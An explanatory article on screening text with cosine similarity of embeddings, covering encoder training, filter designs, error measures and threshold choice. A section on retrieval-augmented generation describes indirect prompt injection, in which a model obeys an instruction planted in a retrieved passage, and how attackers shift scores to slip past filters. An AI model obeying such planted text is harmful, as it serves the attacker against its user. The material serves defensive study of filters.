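# Screening text by the cosine similarity of its embeddings, and how the test fails

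## How text becomes a vector and a similarity score becomes a filter

A text embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a model called an encoder assigns to a piece of text so that related texts lie close together. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots use embeddings to find texts that resemble a given text. The usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which runs from -1 to 1.

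A similarity filter computes the cosine similarity between a text and a reference text, then passes or blocks the text depending on whether the score is above a fixed threshold. Developers use such filters to keep a customer-service chatbot on topic, drop unrelated passages from a set of documents, reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one, and check that a rewritten instruction still matches the original. Some of these filters only save money or time, but others are security controls meant to keep hostile text away from a language model.

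### From text to one vector

Nearly every current encoder follows the same few steps, which *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail for a small model from Google. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table then turns each token into a starting vector, which has 512 numbers in this model. At this point the token "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" as in "bank loan".

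The vectors then pass through a 24-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, so by the last layer "bank" next to "river" has a different vector from "bank" next to "loan".

The output is still one vector per token, so a short sentence might produce twelve and a page six hundred. Comparing texts of different lengths requires reducing these to one vector of fixed size, a step called pooling. EmbeddingGemma 2 uses mean pooling, which averages the token vectors coordinate by coordinate, so that (1, 3) and (3, 1) become (2, 2). Each token of a six-hundred-token page contributes one six-hundredth of the average, so a short insertion hidden in a long document carries little weight. Other encoders use the vector of the first or last token. Schechter Vera,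 Dua and colleagues (2025) found in *EmbeddingGemma* that, for an earlier version of the model, these simple methods tended to beat attention pooling, which combines the token vectors by attention instead of by a fixed rule.

Finally, the model converts the 512-number average into 768 numbers and divides the resulting vector by its length, so that every embedding has length one. The embedding has 768 numbers whether the text is five words or five pages.

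### What training makes close

These steps do not by themselves place related texts near each other. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, showed this with BERT, a widely used language model of the time. They averaged its token vectors without further training and compared the resulting cosines with human ratings of how related two sentences are. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the rank correlation averaged 54.81 over seven test sets. GloVe, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector, scored 61.32 when its vectors were averaged. After further training on labelled sentence pairs, BERT reached 74.89.

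Most encoders now get that further training in contrastive form: it pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes the others apart. In the version that González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025), in *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, used, a batch holds 64 matching pairs. For each text a with partner p, the partners of the 63 other texts serve as non-matches. Training adjusts the encoder to lower this quantity, the loss:

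loss = −log [ exp(cos(a, p) / T) / Σ exp(cos(a, p′) / T) ]

The sum runs over all 64 partners p′, including the correct one. T is a constant called the temperature, set at 0.05. At this temperature, a difference of 0.10 in cosine changes the loss considerably. Suppose the correct partner scores 0.80 and the only other partner scores 0.70. The exponentials are e¹⁶ and e¹⁴, the fraction is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If both scored 0.80, the fraction would fall to 0.50 and the loss would rise to 0.69.

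The loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so adding 0.1 to every cosine in the batch leaves it unchanged. It determines which texts score higher than others, but not the encoder's baseline similarity, which is the score that unrelated texts typically receive.

The people who assemble the training pairs decide what counts as a match. Developers have paired questions with their answers, web page titles with the text below them, and, for encoders of scientific text, the abstracts of papers that cite each other. Matched texts need not agree. A paper that refutes another also cites it, so training pulls their embeddings together. González-Márquez and colleagues treated two excerpts from the same abstract as a match. One pass over 24,347 abstracts from a machine-learning conference raised a model's average score on standard benchmark tasks from 38.9% to 51.8%. Such excerpts share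 little more than a subject, but training on them was enough to produce a large part of the model's benchmark performance.

An encoder's vectors can hold only a limited amount of information, and the training pairs determine what they hold. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, reports that models trained to match similar sentences do well on similarity tests and poorly at search, where a question and its correct answer may have few words in common. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, changed the non-matching pairs by adding sentences in which a small edit changes the meaning, such as a negation or a swap of who did what to whom. The edited sentences then scored lower against their originals, clearly for negations and less clearly for swaps. But the encoders got worse at ordinary search, by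 8 to 9% on three small models and 40% on a larger one.

EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained in three stages. In the first two, it learned almost entirely by reproducing the vectors of a larger Google encoder, and only the last relied on contrastive pairs of its own. The larger encoder's training therefore partly determines which texts EmbeddingGemma 2 places close together.

### The cosine, worked by hand

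For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the dot product: multiply the two vectors position by position and add up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of squares. Here are three short texts with invented vectors of three numbers:

| Text | Vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my flight to Oslo" | u = (3, 4, 0) | 5 |
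| "Call off my Oslo trip" | v = (4, 3, 0) | 5 |
| "Boil the rice for ten minutes" | w = (3, 0, 4) | 5 |

The dot product of the two travel sentences' vectors is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. Dividing by the product of their lengths, 25, gives a cosine similarity of 0.96, which is an angle of about 16 degrees. The dot product for the first travel sentence and the rice sentence is 9, which gives a similarity of 9 / 25 = 0.36 and an angle of about 69 degrees.

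If we double v to (8, 6, 0), its length becomes 10 and its dot product with u becomes 48, so the cosine is 48 / 50, which is still 0.96. This is because the cosine measures only direction, which doubling a vector does not change. The dot product, however, doubles from 24 to 48. Google's course page *Measuring similarity from embeddings* points out that popular items, such as much-watched videos, tend to have long vectors, so ranking by dot product favours them.

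For vectors of length one, the dot product equals the cosine similarity. Dividing u and v by their length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), whose dot product is 0.96. Encoders that output vectors of length one make this division unnecessary. The cosine formula fails only for a vector of zeros, which has no direction.

### Scoring two texts separately or together

The encoder processes each text separately until that last multiplication. A cross-encoder takes both texts together and outputs one score, so attention can link any token in one text to any token in the other. Its scores are usually better. When Reimers and Gurevych scored pairs of arguments on a controversial topic absent from the training data, the cross-encoder's correlation with human ratings was about 7 points higher than that of separate embeddings.

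Cross-encoders need far more computation than separate embedding. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes 49,995,000 cross-encoder runs, one for every possible pair, which Reimers and Gurevych estimated at about 65 hours on a graphics processor of the day. Separate embedding takes 10,000 runs, about 5 seconds, plus a hundredth of a second to compute the cosines. A search service can also embed its documents once and store the vectors, whereas a cross-encoder's work depends on the query, so, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains, N documents need N new runs for every query. The documentation of Sentence Transformers, the software library that came out of the 2019 work, describes the common compromise, in which embeddings fetch a shortlist and a cross-encoder re-orders it.

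Using separate embeddings instead of a cross-encoder saves a filter more computation when there are more reference texts. Checking one message against a thousand stored examples takes one encoder run and a thousand quick multiplications, while a cross-encoder needs a thousand runs. Checking it against one system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a chatbot) takes one run either way. The difference in speed also depends on the size of the cross-encoder. In timings from *DualView* (2026), cosine scoring with stored document vectors took 3.1 milliseconds per query, two large cross-encoders took about 22, and a very small one took 3.7. Speed is therefore a strong reason to use separate embeddings for search, but a fairly weak one for screening a single text against a single reference.

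### Retrieved documents and the instructions hidden in them

Many of the filters discussed here are part of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question. The operator splits a document collection into passages, embeds each one and stores the vectors. The system then embeds each incoming question, picks the passages with the highest cosine similarity to it and adds them to the model's input alongside the question.

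The model receives all of this as one stream of text, and a passage can contain a sentence phrased as a command. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material that a model reads during a task, to make it do something its user did not ask for. In an example from *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026), a user asks who designed the Oriental Courts. One retrieved passage contains the answer followed by a planted instruction to write a shoe advertisement, and the model writes the advertisement. The attacker needs access only to a document that the system will fetch, not to the model or its system prompt. *MINE* distinguishes this from poisoning, in which a planted passage supplies a false answer but does not replace the task.

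The hostile passage reached the model because it scored well against the question. Scoring the same passage and question again with the same encoder would give the same result. A similarity filter placed after retrieval can reject passages that retrieval let through only if it uses a stricter threshold, a different encoder, a different reference text, or smaller pieces of text.

### One rule, three uses

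Write e(x) for the embedding of a text x, r for the reference text and t for the threshold. The basic filter is then:

pass x if cos(e(x), e(r)) ≥ t; otherwise block x

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, used a keyword search to look for this pattern in published software and found 36 candidates. Frias read 11 of them, and 9 were cosine filters, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.

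The most common filter accepts text that is similar enough to a benign reference, such as the user's request or the chatbot's system prompt. For example, a cache can reuse a stored answer when the new question scores at least 0.8 against the old one. The defence in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) likewise discards retrieved documents that score below a threshold. This can remove relevant documents too; with LaBSE, one of the encoders tested, the share of relevant documents that the search recovered fell from 0.5419 to nearly zero.

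A filter can also block text that is similar to known bad examples, such as a stored collection of past attacks. A high score then leads to rejection instead of acceptance. The closest case in Frias's survey is a component of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, that drops a document as redundant when its similarity to another reaches 0.95.

The remaining use is to raise an alarm when a text drifts from an approved version. Developers usually define drift as 1 − cosine and set a limit on it. A production system that Frias audited allowed a drift of up to 0.4 (a cosine of 0.60) between an instruction and its rewrite. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) compares a chatbot's live reply with a sample acceptable reply. It sends replies with large drift for review instead of blocking them, since legitimate replies vary.

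The drift alarm uses the same calculation as the first filter, with an approved text as the reference, but it relies on a much stronger conclusion from the score. A document that scores 0.85 against a request is probably about the same subject. The alarm works only if a rewritten instruction with that score means the same thing as the original, and contrastive training on citations or page titles gives little reason to expect that.

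The same scoring error also does different damage depending on how the score is used. Suppose a text scores 0.70 instead of 0.55, and the similarity threshold is 0.60 in every case. The filter with a benign reference admits a passage it should have dropped, possibly one with a planted instruction. The filter with a bad example blocks an innocent message, such as a student's question about how injection attacks work. The drift alarm computes a distance of 0.30 instead of 0.45, which is under its limit of 0.40, so an altered instruction replaces the approved one with no warning.

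A score that is too low causes the opposite errors. The first filter drops a useful passage, the blocklist admits an attack, and the drift alarm flags a faithful rewrite. An attacker therefore tries to raise the score against the first filter and the drift alarm, and to lower it against the blocklist. Raising the threshold makes the first filter and the drift alarm stricter but the blocklist more lenient.

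### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless text that the filter stops or flags, and a false negative is an unwanted text that it lets through. The table gives ten invented scores against a benign reference, with a threshold of 0.60.

| Text | Score | Kind | Filter's action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | harmless | pass | correct |
| 2 | 0.86 | harmless | pass | correct |
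| 3 | 0.82 | harmless | pass | correct |
| 4 | 0.74 | harmless | pass | correct |
| 5 | 0.72 | unwanted | pass | false negative |
| 6 | 0.70 | harmless | pass | correct |
| 7 | 0.66 | harmless | pass | correct |
| 8 | 0.63 | harmless | pass | correct |
| 9 | 0.52 | harmless | block | false positive |
| 10 | 0.35 | unwanted | block | correct |

The filter classifies eight of the ten texts correctly, an accuracy of 80%. A filter that passed everything would have the same accuracy, because eight of the texts are harmless. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on each of the two classes. The filter classifies 7 of 8 harmless texts and 1 of 2 unwanted ones correctly, so its balanced accuracy is (0.875 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.69. Passing everything gives 0.50, the same as guessing. With the threshold at 0.73, the filter would stop both unwanted texts and half of the harmless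 ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive text scores above a random negative one. The "positive" class is the one that should score higher, which here is the harmless texts. (In "false positive", the word has the opposite sense.) Eight harmless and two unwanted texts make 16 pairs. Four harmless texts score above text 5 and all eight score above text 10, so the AUROC is 12 / 16 = 0.75. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 means that unwanted texts tend to score higher than harmless ones. A filter can still perform badly when the AUROC is good if its threshold is in the wrong place.

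Error rates also need reading against how rare attacks are. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, measured the drift between emails with injected instructions and clean versions of the same emails, after training four encoders on such pairs. On 51,603 test pairs, half of them clean, the alarms caught between 82% and 95% of the injected texts and flagged between 1.7% and 5.5% of the clean ones. (These rates are approximate: for one encoder the reported precision, the share of alarms that are real, implies a false positive rate near 0.3% and not the 1.7% given.)

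The encoder that catches 94.5% of attacks and flags 2.2% of harmless emails would do much worse in a mailbox of 10,000 emails with ten attacks. It would catch nine or ten of the attacks but also flag about 220 harmless emails, so only roughly one alarm in 24 would be real. On the test set, where half the examples were attacks, 96% of its alarms were real. The test also compares each email with a clean version of itself, which a stranger's email doesn't come with.

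These measures describe only the filter, whereas attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their aim, describes the whole system. It can be lower than the share of unwanted texts that get through the filter, because the language model may ignore an instruction that reaches it. It also depends on the attacker. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, will usually do better than someone reusing a stock phrase. A filter that blocks every document brings the rate to zero but leaves the user without an answer, so Phan and colleagues also judge a defence on answer accuracy.

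## What counts as relevant, and how well the score tracks topic

Someone has to label each text as harmless or unwanted before anyone can count a filter's errors, and the labels depend on what the filter is for. Developers usually say a similarity filter checks whether a text is relevant, which can mean at least four things: the text is about the same topic as the reference, it says the same thing as the reference, it helps answer the question, or the system may act on it.

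### Four questions about one mortgage

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives mortgage advice, and a customer asks, "Can I repay part of my fixed-rate mortgage early without a charge?" That question is the reference text. The system then receives four other texts.

| Incoming text | Same topic? | Helps answer? | Says the same thing? | May the chatbot act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "A fixed-rate mortgage keeps the same interest rate for an agreed period." | yes | no | no | yes |
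| B. "You may overpay 10% of the balance each year free of charge." | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C. "Is there a fee for paying off some of my fixed-rate home loan ahead of time?" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| D. "Waive the early repayment charge on this customer's fixed-rate mortgage." | yes | no | no | no |

A perfect topic filter would pass all four and block a request for a Python script. A cosine score can plausibly indicate whether a text is on topic, because contrastive training moves the embeddings of texts that share a subject closer together.

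The next two columns require different rankings. A search for helpful passages should rank B first, while a cache looking for an earlier version of the same question should rank C first. A single score against a single reference gives only one ranking, so it can't serve both. Developers can train an encoder for either goal, but even then, texts with similar wording may not have the same meaning.

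Permission depends on facts outside the two texts. If D came from a loan officer through the bank's own system, the chatbot might be allowed to pass it on, but if D came from a retrieved web page, the chatbot should not. D has the same embedding, and therefore the same score, in both cases. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a test of whether chatbots keep to their assigned role, makes a similar distinction. Its chatbot profiles forbid out-of-domain topics, but they also forbid processing transactions and revealing sensitive data, which can be on topic.

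Published software does not always separate these questions. Frias's audit includes a component of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for language-model applications, that uses a cosine threshold of 0.8 to decide whether an answer is correct.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, measured the gap between "same topic" and "helps answer". They gave an offline assistant on a Raspberry Pi 950 passages from 28 articles and asked it 300 questions. The passages answered 100 of the questions. Another 100 were trick questions, each about a passage that did not answer it, and the last 100 were about seven articles left out of the collection. The filter kept a question if its cosine with the best-matching passage reached about 0.50, a threshold chosen to keep roughly 90% of the answerable questions.

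| Type of question | Mean score | AUROC against answerable questions | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.60 | – | 9% |
| On topic, but no answer in the passage | 0.56 | 0.68 | 28% |
| About an article not in the collection | 0.44 | 0.97 | 88% |

The score separated covered subjects from uncovered ones very well, but it only weakly indicated whether the collection contained an answer. The 0.04 difference between the first two rows is about half the typical spread of scores within each group. The true result may be slightly better than 0.68, because the researchers did not check whether another passage answered the trick questions.

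The filter was also strongest on questions about missing articles, where it was least needed because the three language models tested already declined between 91% and 99% of them without any filter. For the largest model, adding the filter to the other checks raised the share of trick questions declined from 77% to 84%, but reduced its correct answers from 75 to 68.

### The case for the filter

Still, topic is often worth checking. A healthcare chatbot that writes computer programs on request runs up costs for its operator, and one that strays into legal advice creates a compliance problem. A similarity filter can address these problems before a product has any users, because it needs only a reference text or a few examples.

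Cosine screening is also fast. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a safety filter for prompts, a small encoder took about 35 milliseconds per request, and the fastest trained classifier added about 2 milliseconds. A plain cosine comparison would add less than that.

Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built such a filter for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls, to stop strangers from using its paid language model for free. They averaged the embeddings of 86 genuine questions into one reference vector, called a centroid, and refused any query whose similarity to it fell below a threshold. They set the threshold using the same 86 questions and 86 unrelated ones. With three of the five encoders they tried, the filter refused all 34 unrelated questions in English, even though the reference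 questions were in Japanese. With the other two, it refused 79% and 82%.

The encoder mattered much more when the researchers placed five export-control terms in front of 336 unrelated questions. With the largest encoder, the filter still refused all of them, but with another it refused only 9%. With that second encoder, the score depended more on vocabulary than on subject.

Rzepka and colleagues reported how many unrelated questions the filters refused, but not how many new, valid questions they refused. A filter that refused everything would score 100% on this measure, and some models come close to refusing everything. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026) asked 22 language models to send questions to a law, finance or healthcare service, or reject them. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, rejected 99.97%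 of the unsuitable questions but sent only 18% of the valid ones to the right service.

### A good ranking and a poor filter

In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) tested the common arrangement in which the reference text is the chatbot's system prompt. Their work at Singapore's Government Technology Agency concerned filters that developers could build before launch, without real user data. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write system prompts for many specialised chatbots, along with on-topic and off-topic user prompts for each. They then compared several methods on 17,201 pairs of system prompt and user prompt that they had kept out of training.

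Here the off-topic prompts are the positive class, so recall is the share of them that the filter catches. Precision is still the share of alarms that are correct.

| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with a threshold | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Cross-encoder without training for this task | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Embedding model with a trained classifier | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
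| Cross-encoder trained for this task | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked directly | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The cosine ranked the prompts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but the filter missed 58% of the off-topic ones. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which was so low that most off-topic prompts scored above it, as did almost every on-topic prompt. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the filter would correctly flag about 420 off-topic prompts and wrongly flag about 13 on-topic ones.

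Raising the threshold would catch more off-topic prompts but also block more on-topic ones. Chua and colleagues do not give results for other thresholds, but if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 would allow a threshold that classified about 81% of each group correctly. Out of 1,000 prompts of each kind, the filter would then catch 810 off-topic prompts instead of 420, and wrongly block 190 on-topic prompts instead of 13. If only one prompt in twenty were off topic, it would block more than four on-topic prompts for every off-topic one it caught, so a help desk might reasonably prefer the original threshold. The low recall was therefore due partly to the choice of threshold and partly to an overlap in scores that no threshold can remove.

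The untrained cross-encoder did worse than the cosine even though it processed both texts together. It was built to score how similar two sentences are in meaning, and a customer's question doesn't mean the same thing as a description of the chatbot's job. It therefore flagged most prompts, both on-topic and off-topic. Its precision and recall imply that it would have blocked about 825 of 1,000 on-topic prompts. Much of the improvement in the trained versions came from training them to score whether a prompt is relevant to the chatbot's job instead of whether the two texts have similar meanings.

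The embedding-based classifier, which used trained layers instead of the cosine, also reached 0.99. This suggests that embeddings can carry more information about topic than the angle between them does. The comparison is rough, because the classifier started from a different encoder and its added layers let information pass between the two texts. The agency has used trained off-topic filters internally since September 2024.

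Some later work also keeps the embeddings and drops the single threshold. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, group the embeddings of known requests into several clusters, learn a boundary around each, and reject anything outside all of them. They report better detection than the other methods they compared. Using several clusters can help because a chatbot's permitted requests may have little in common. For example, a bank's customers ask about lost cards and about interest rates, and a single average vector may be close to neither.

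Training does not always fix the low recall, though. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compares methods on CLINC150, a public collection of requests to a virtual assistant that includes some it does not support. RoBERTa, an older language model trained for the task, caught 58.1% of the unsupported requests, and Claude caught 85.6%. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 73.0 and 85.0. These work out to a precision of about 98% for RoBERTa and 84% for Claude. Like the Singapore cosine filter, RoBERTa had few false alarms but many misses, while Claude caught more unsupported requests but raised more false alarms.

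### When a slower model adds almost nothing

A cross-encoder, the obvious upgrade for a cosine filter, was hardly worth using in at least one test. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for coding assistants that drift over a long session, for example by forgetting a user's instruction to verify work before reporting success. The monitor compares each new user prompt with short sentences, called anchors, that describe either good working habits or mistakes. It averages the three highest cosines in each group, subtracts the average for mistakes from the average for good habits, and issues a warning if the result is low.

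On 100 test prompts, half of them labelled as drift, the cosine version reached an AUROC of 0.9232. A cross-encoder scoring the same prompts and anchors reached 0.9240, but took 5,929 milliseconds per prompt instead of 164, about 36 times as long. The improvement of 0.0008 is equivalent to ranking two more of the 2,500 pairs of drift and non-drift prompts correctly.

Wang attributes this to the shortness of the anchors, which have at most about 30 tokens. The useful connections between a prompt and such a short sentence are mostly shared keywords, which separate embeddings already capture. Longer texts contain more connections that a cross-encoder can use. In a search test with 500 questions, re-ranking long conversations with the same cross-encoder raised the share of questions with a correct conversation ranked first from 57.6% to 80.2%.

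The explanation is plausible, but the test was biased towards the cosine. Before the comparison, Wang checked which test prompts the cosine version misclassified and added ten reworded examples to the anchors. This raised the AUROC on the same prompts from 0.835 to 0.923, so the higher figure does not estimate performance on new prompts. The abstract gives 0.83 for prompts from real coding sessions, but the results are still marked as forthcoming in the section describing that test. The test set is also small enough for chance to affect the results. A random score had an AUROC of 0.44 on it, when 0.50 would be expected.

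The wording of the anchors mattered much more than the choice of model. The first anchors were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", which gave an AUROC of 0.51, no better than guessing. Rewriting them as first-person descriptions of concrete tasks, closer in form to real prompts, raised it to 0.79. The cosine depended on the form of the text as well as its subject. A filter that compares customers' questions with a system prompt may have the same problem, because system prompts are usually written as instructions.

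### A filter in use on the railways

Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, describe an Italian engineering company's assistant that answers engineers' questions about three European railway specifications. Early users asked for protection against off-topic questions and other misuse, and the developers added two cosine-similarity checks.

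The first check compares the question with each retrieved passage, usually three, and averages the scores. If the average is below 0.3, the system returns a standard refusal. The second compares the finished answer with the same passages and rejects it if the average is below 0.5. The developers chose both thresholds after testing, and neither would necessarily suit another system. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, the questions about missing articles had an average similarity of 0.44 to their best-matching passage, so a threshold of 0.3 would have let nearly all of them through.

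Averaging can also cause false alarms. Suppose one passage contains the answer and scores 0.60, while the other two are poor matches at 0.10 each. The average is about 0.27, and the system refuses a question it could have answered. In the first round of testing, users saw the refusal message when it was not needed. The developers then changed the retrieval method and the model's instructions, and testers reported an improvement. Russo and colleagues say the check is partly meant to catch such retrieval failures, so some of these refusals may have been the filter working as intended on a valid question. They do not give error rates for either check.

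The second check is meant to catch invented answers and faulty reasoning as well as off-topic answers. A low score can reveal an answer that strays from the passages' topic. But an answer that gives the wrong braking distance is still about braking distances, so it would probably score well.

### Easy examples and synthetic data

A topic filter's measured performance depends heavily on the off-topic examples used to test it. A request for a Python script is easy for a mortgage chatbot to reject, while a question about car loans is much harder. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different kind of detector, which uses a language model's internal activity. Detection was much harder when the permitted and forbidden texts came from the same source and differed only in subject.

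When a test mixes two kinds of negative example, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, these were 0.97 for questions about missing articles and 0.68 for the trick questions. The same filter would therefore score 0.94 on a test with nine missing-article questions for every trick question, about 0.83 on an equal mix, and 0.71 with the proportions reversed.

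The off-topic prompts that Chua and colleagues describe include requests for Python programs and conversations about hobbies. They also added unusual cases, but those they list are very short, very long or multilingual prompts, which are not necessarily close to the permitted topic. Prompts like these probably make every method in their comparison, including the plain cosine, look more accurate than it is.

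Synthetic data gives the trained classifiers a further advantage. GPT-4o was instructed to make each prompt either on or off topic, so the data probably contains few of the ambiguous messages that real customers send. A classifier can also learn the habits of the model that wrote its training data. The researchers checked for this with prompts from Gemini, Claude and Llama models, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A quirk of GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to explain the high score, but the check does not show how the classifiers would do with human writing, and the researchers warn that real use might differ significantly.

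Results on real messages can be far lower. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, built off-topic filters for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers common questions about a cash management product. They trained the filters on 250 real queries and 250 synthetic off-topic ones, but tested them only on real queries, using 200 human-labelled examples of which 46 were off topic. Their best filter, a small language model, had a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two classes) of 0.66. A classifier built on an embedding model scored 0.54, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, prompted to do the same task, scored 0.45.

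Even the best of these was right on only 76% of the queries. A filter that passed everything would have been right on 77%, but its macro F1 would have been only 0.44 because it would have caught none of the off-topic queries. The exact scores are uncertain because there were just 46 off-topic queries, all from a single product, and the bank's definition of its topic may be unusually hard to apply. Still, the gap between 0.66 here and the F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 for the trained classifiers in Singapore is too large to ignore when choosing a filter based on synthetic tests.

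## What a given score means and where to set the threshold

A developer who copies the threshold from the Raspberry Pi assistant or the railway assistant but uses a different encoder could get a filter that passes almost everything or almost nothing.

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, measured how much the encoder matters by scoring 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, a public test set in which people rated how similar two sentences are. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the human ratings were at least 0.8 for 24.5% of the pairs. The table shows the results of a cosine threshold of 0.8 for six common encoders. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the 24.5%.

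| Encoder | Pairs accepted | Accepted pairs that people rated similar | Similar pairs that the threshold accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 52% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 72% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 70% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 89% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | about 100% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | about 100% |

With all-mpnet, the threshold misses nearly half of the similar pairs. With gte-base, it catches almost all of them but also flags most of the dissimilar pairs. Pairs scoring close to 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 with the first three encoders, but about 0.2 with the last two.

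All six encoders ranked the pairs in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, so the encoders at the bottom of the table are not worse at measuring similarity. The highest correlation was for e5-base. The encoders differ mainly in where their scores fall on the scale.

### What unrelated texts score

Most encoders produce vectors that tend to point in similar directions. This is called anisotropy, and it raises the baseline similarity between unrelated texts. If an encoder spread its vectors evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would score close to 0, with a typical deviation of about 0.04 for vectors of 768 numbers.

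*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) lists the average cosine between random sentences for 19 encoders. The average is 0.02 for all-MiniLM-L6, 0.32 for BGE-base and 0.70 for E5-large. For GPT-2, an older language model not trained for similarity, it is 0.996.

Unrelated texts can have high cosine similarity. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user of an E5 encoder reported 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read", and 0.82 for "here" and a string of random letters. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee, 2026) reports scores of 0.77, 0.93 and 0.85 from three biomedical language models for a cortisol reading and stock-market volatility. This was one of only two unrelated pairs in a ten-pair test, and the models had not yet been trained for similarity, so the example illustrates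 the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

E5 did have such training. On the model's page, *e5 large*, its developers say that scores fall between about 0.7 and 1.0 because they set the temperature, the constant T in the contrastive loss, to 0.01. In the earlier example with T at 0.05, a correct partner at 0.80 and a wrong one at 0.70 gave a loss of 0.13. With T at 0.01, scores of 0.80 and 0.78 give the same loss. Training can therefore succeed while all the scores stay in a narrow, high range.

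The developers add that this should not matter, because search depends only on the order of the scores. That is true for a search engine that returns the ten best matches whatever they score, but the actual scores matter a great deal for a filter with a fixed threshold.

### A model with one shared direction

A simple model shows what a high baseline does to a threshold. Suppose every embedding has length one and contains the same component along one common direction, m. Let c be the square of that component. Two embeddings are then

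u = √c · m + √(1−c) · a
v = √c · m + √(1−c) · b

where a and b have length one and are perpendicular to m. They hold whatever distinguishes the two texts. Let s be the cosine between a and b. When we multiply out the dot product of u and v, the terms that mix m with a or b are zero, which leaves

cos(u, v) = c + (1−c)s

An encoder with c = 0.6 gives unrelated texts (s = 0) a score of 0.6 and related texts (s = 0.5) a score of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The table compares this encoder with one that has almost no shared component.

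| Similarity of what remains, s | Cosine with c = 0.02 | Cosine with c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

A cosine threshold of 0.8 requires s to be at least 0.5 with the second encoder and about 0.8 with the first. A developer who has chosen a threshold t for s can get the same decisions by setting the cosine threshold to c + (1−c)t.

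The ranking stays the same because c + (1−c)s rises whenever s rises. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it does not change. In this model, the only harm from a high baseline is that it makes a badly placed threshold likely.

We can easily estimate c by averaging the embeddings of many varied texts. The squared length of this mean vector equals the average cosine between two random texts, which in the model is exactly c if the remaining parts average out to zero. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, computed mean vectors for 38 encoders from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. The vectors' lengths ranged from 0.19 to 0.86, which implies baselines from about 0.04 to 0.74.

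The baseline can change between versions of the same encoder. The BGE page *bge base en* states that the model's scores lie roughly between 0.6 and 1, and recommends version 1.5, which reduces the problem. Ren and colleagues' mean lengths of 0.82 for the old version and 0.59 for the new one imply baselines of 0.67 and 0.35. A threshold of 0.6 would pass most unrelated texts with the old version but few with the new one.

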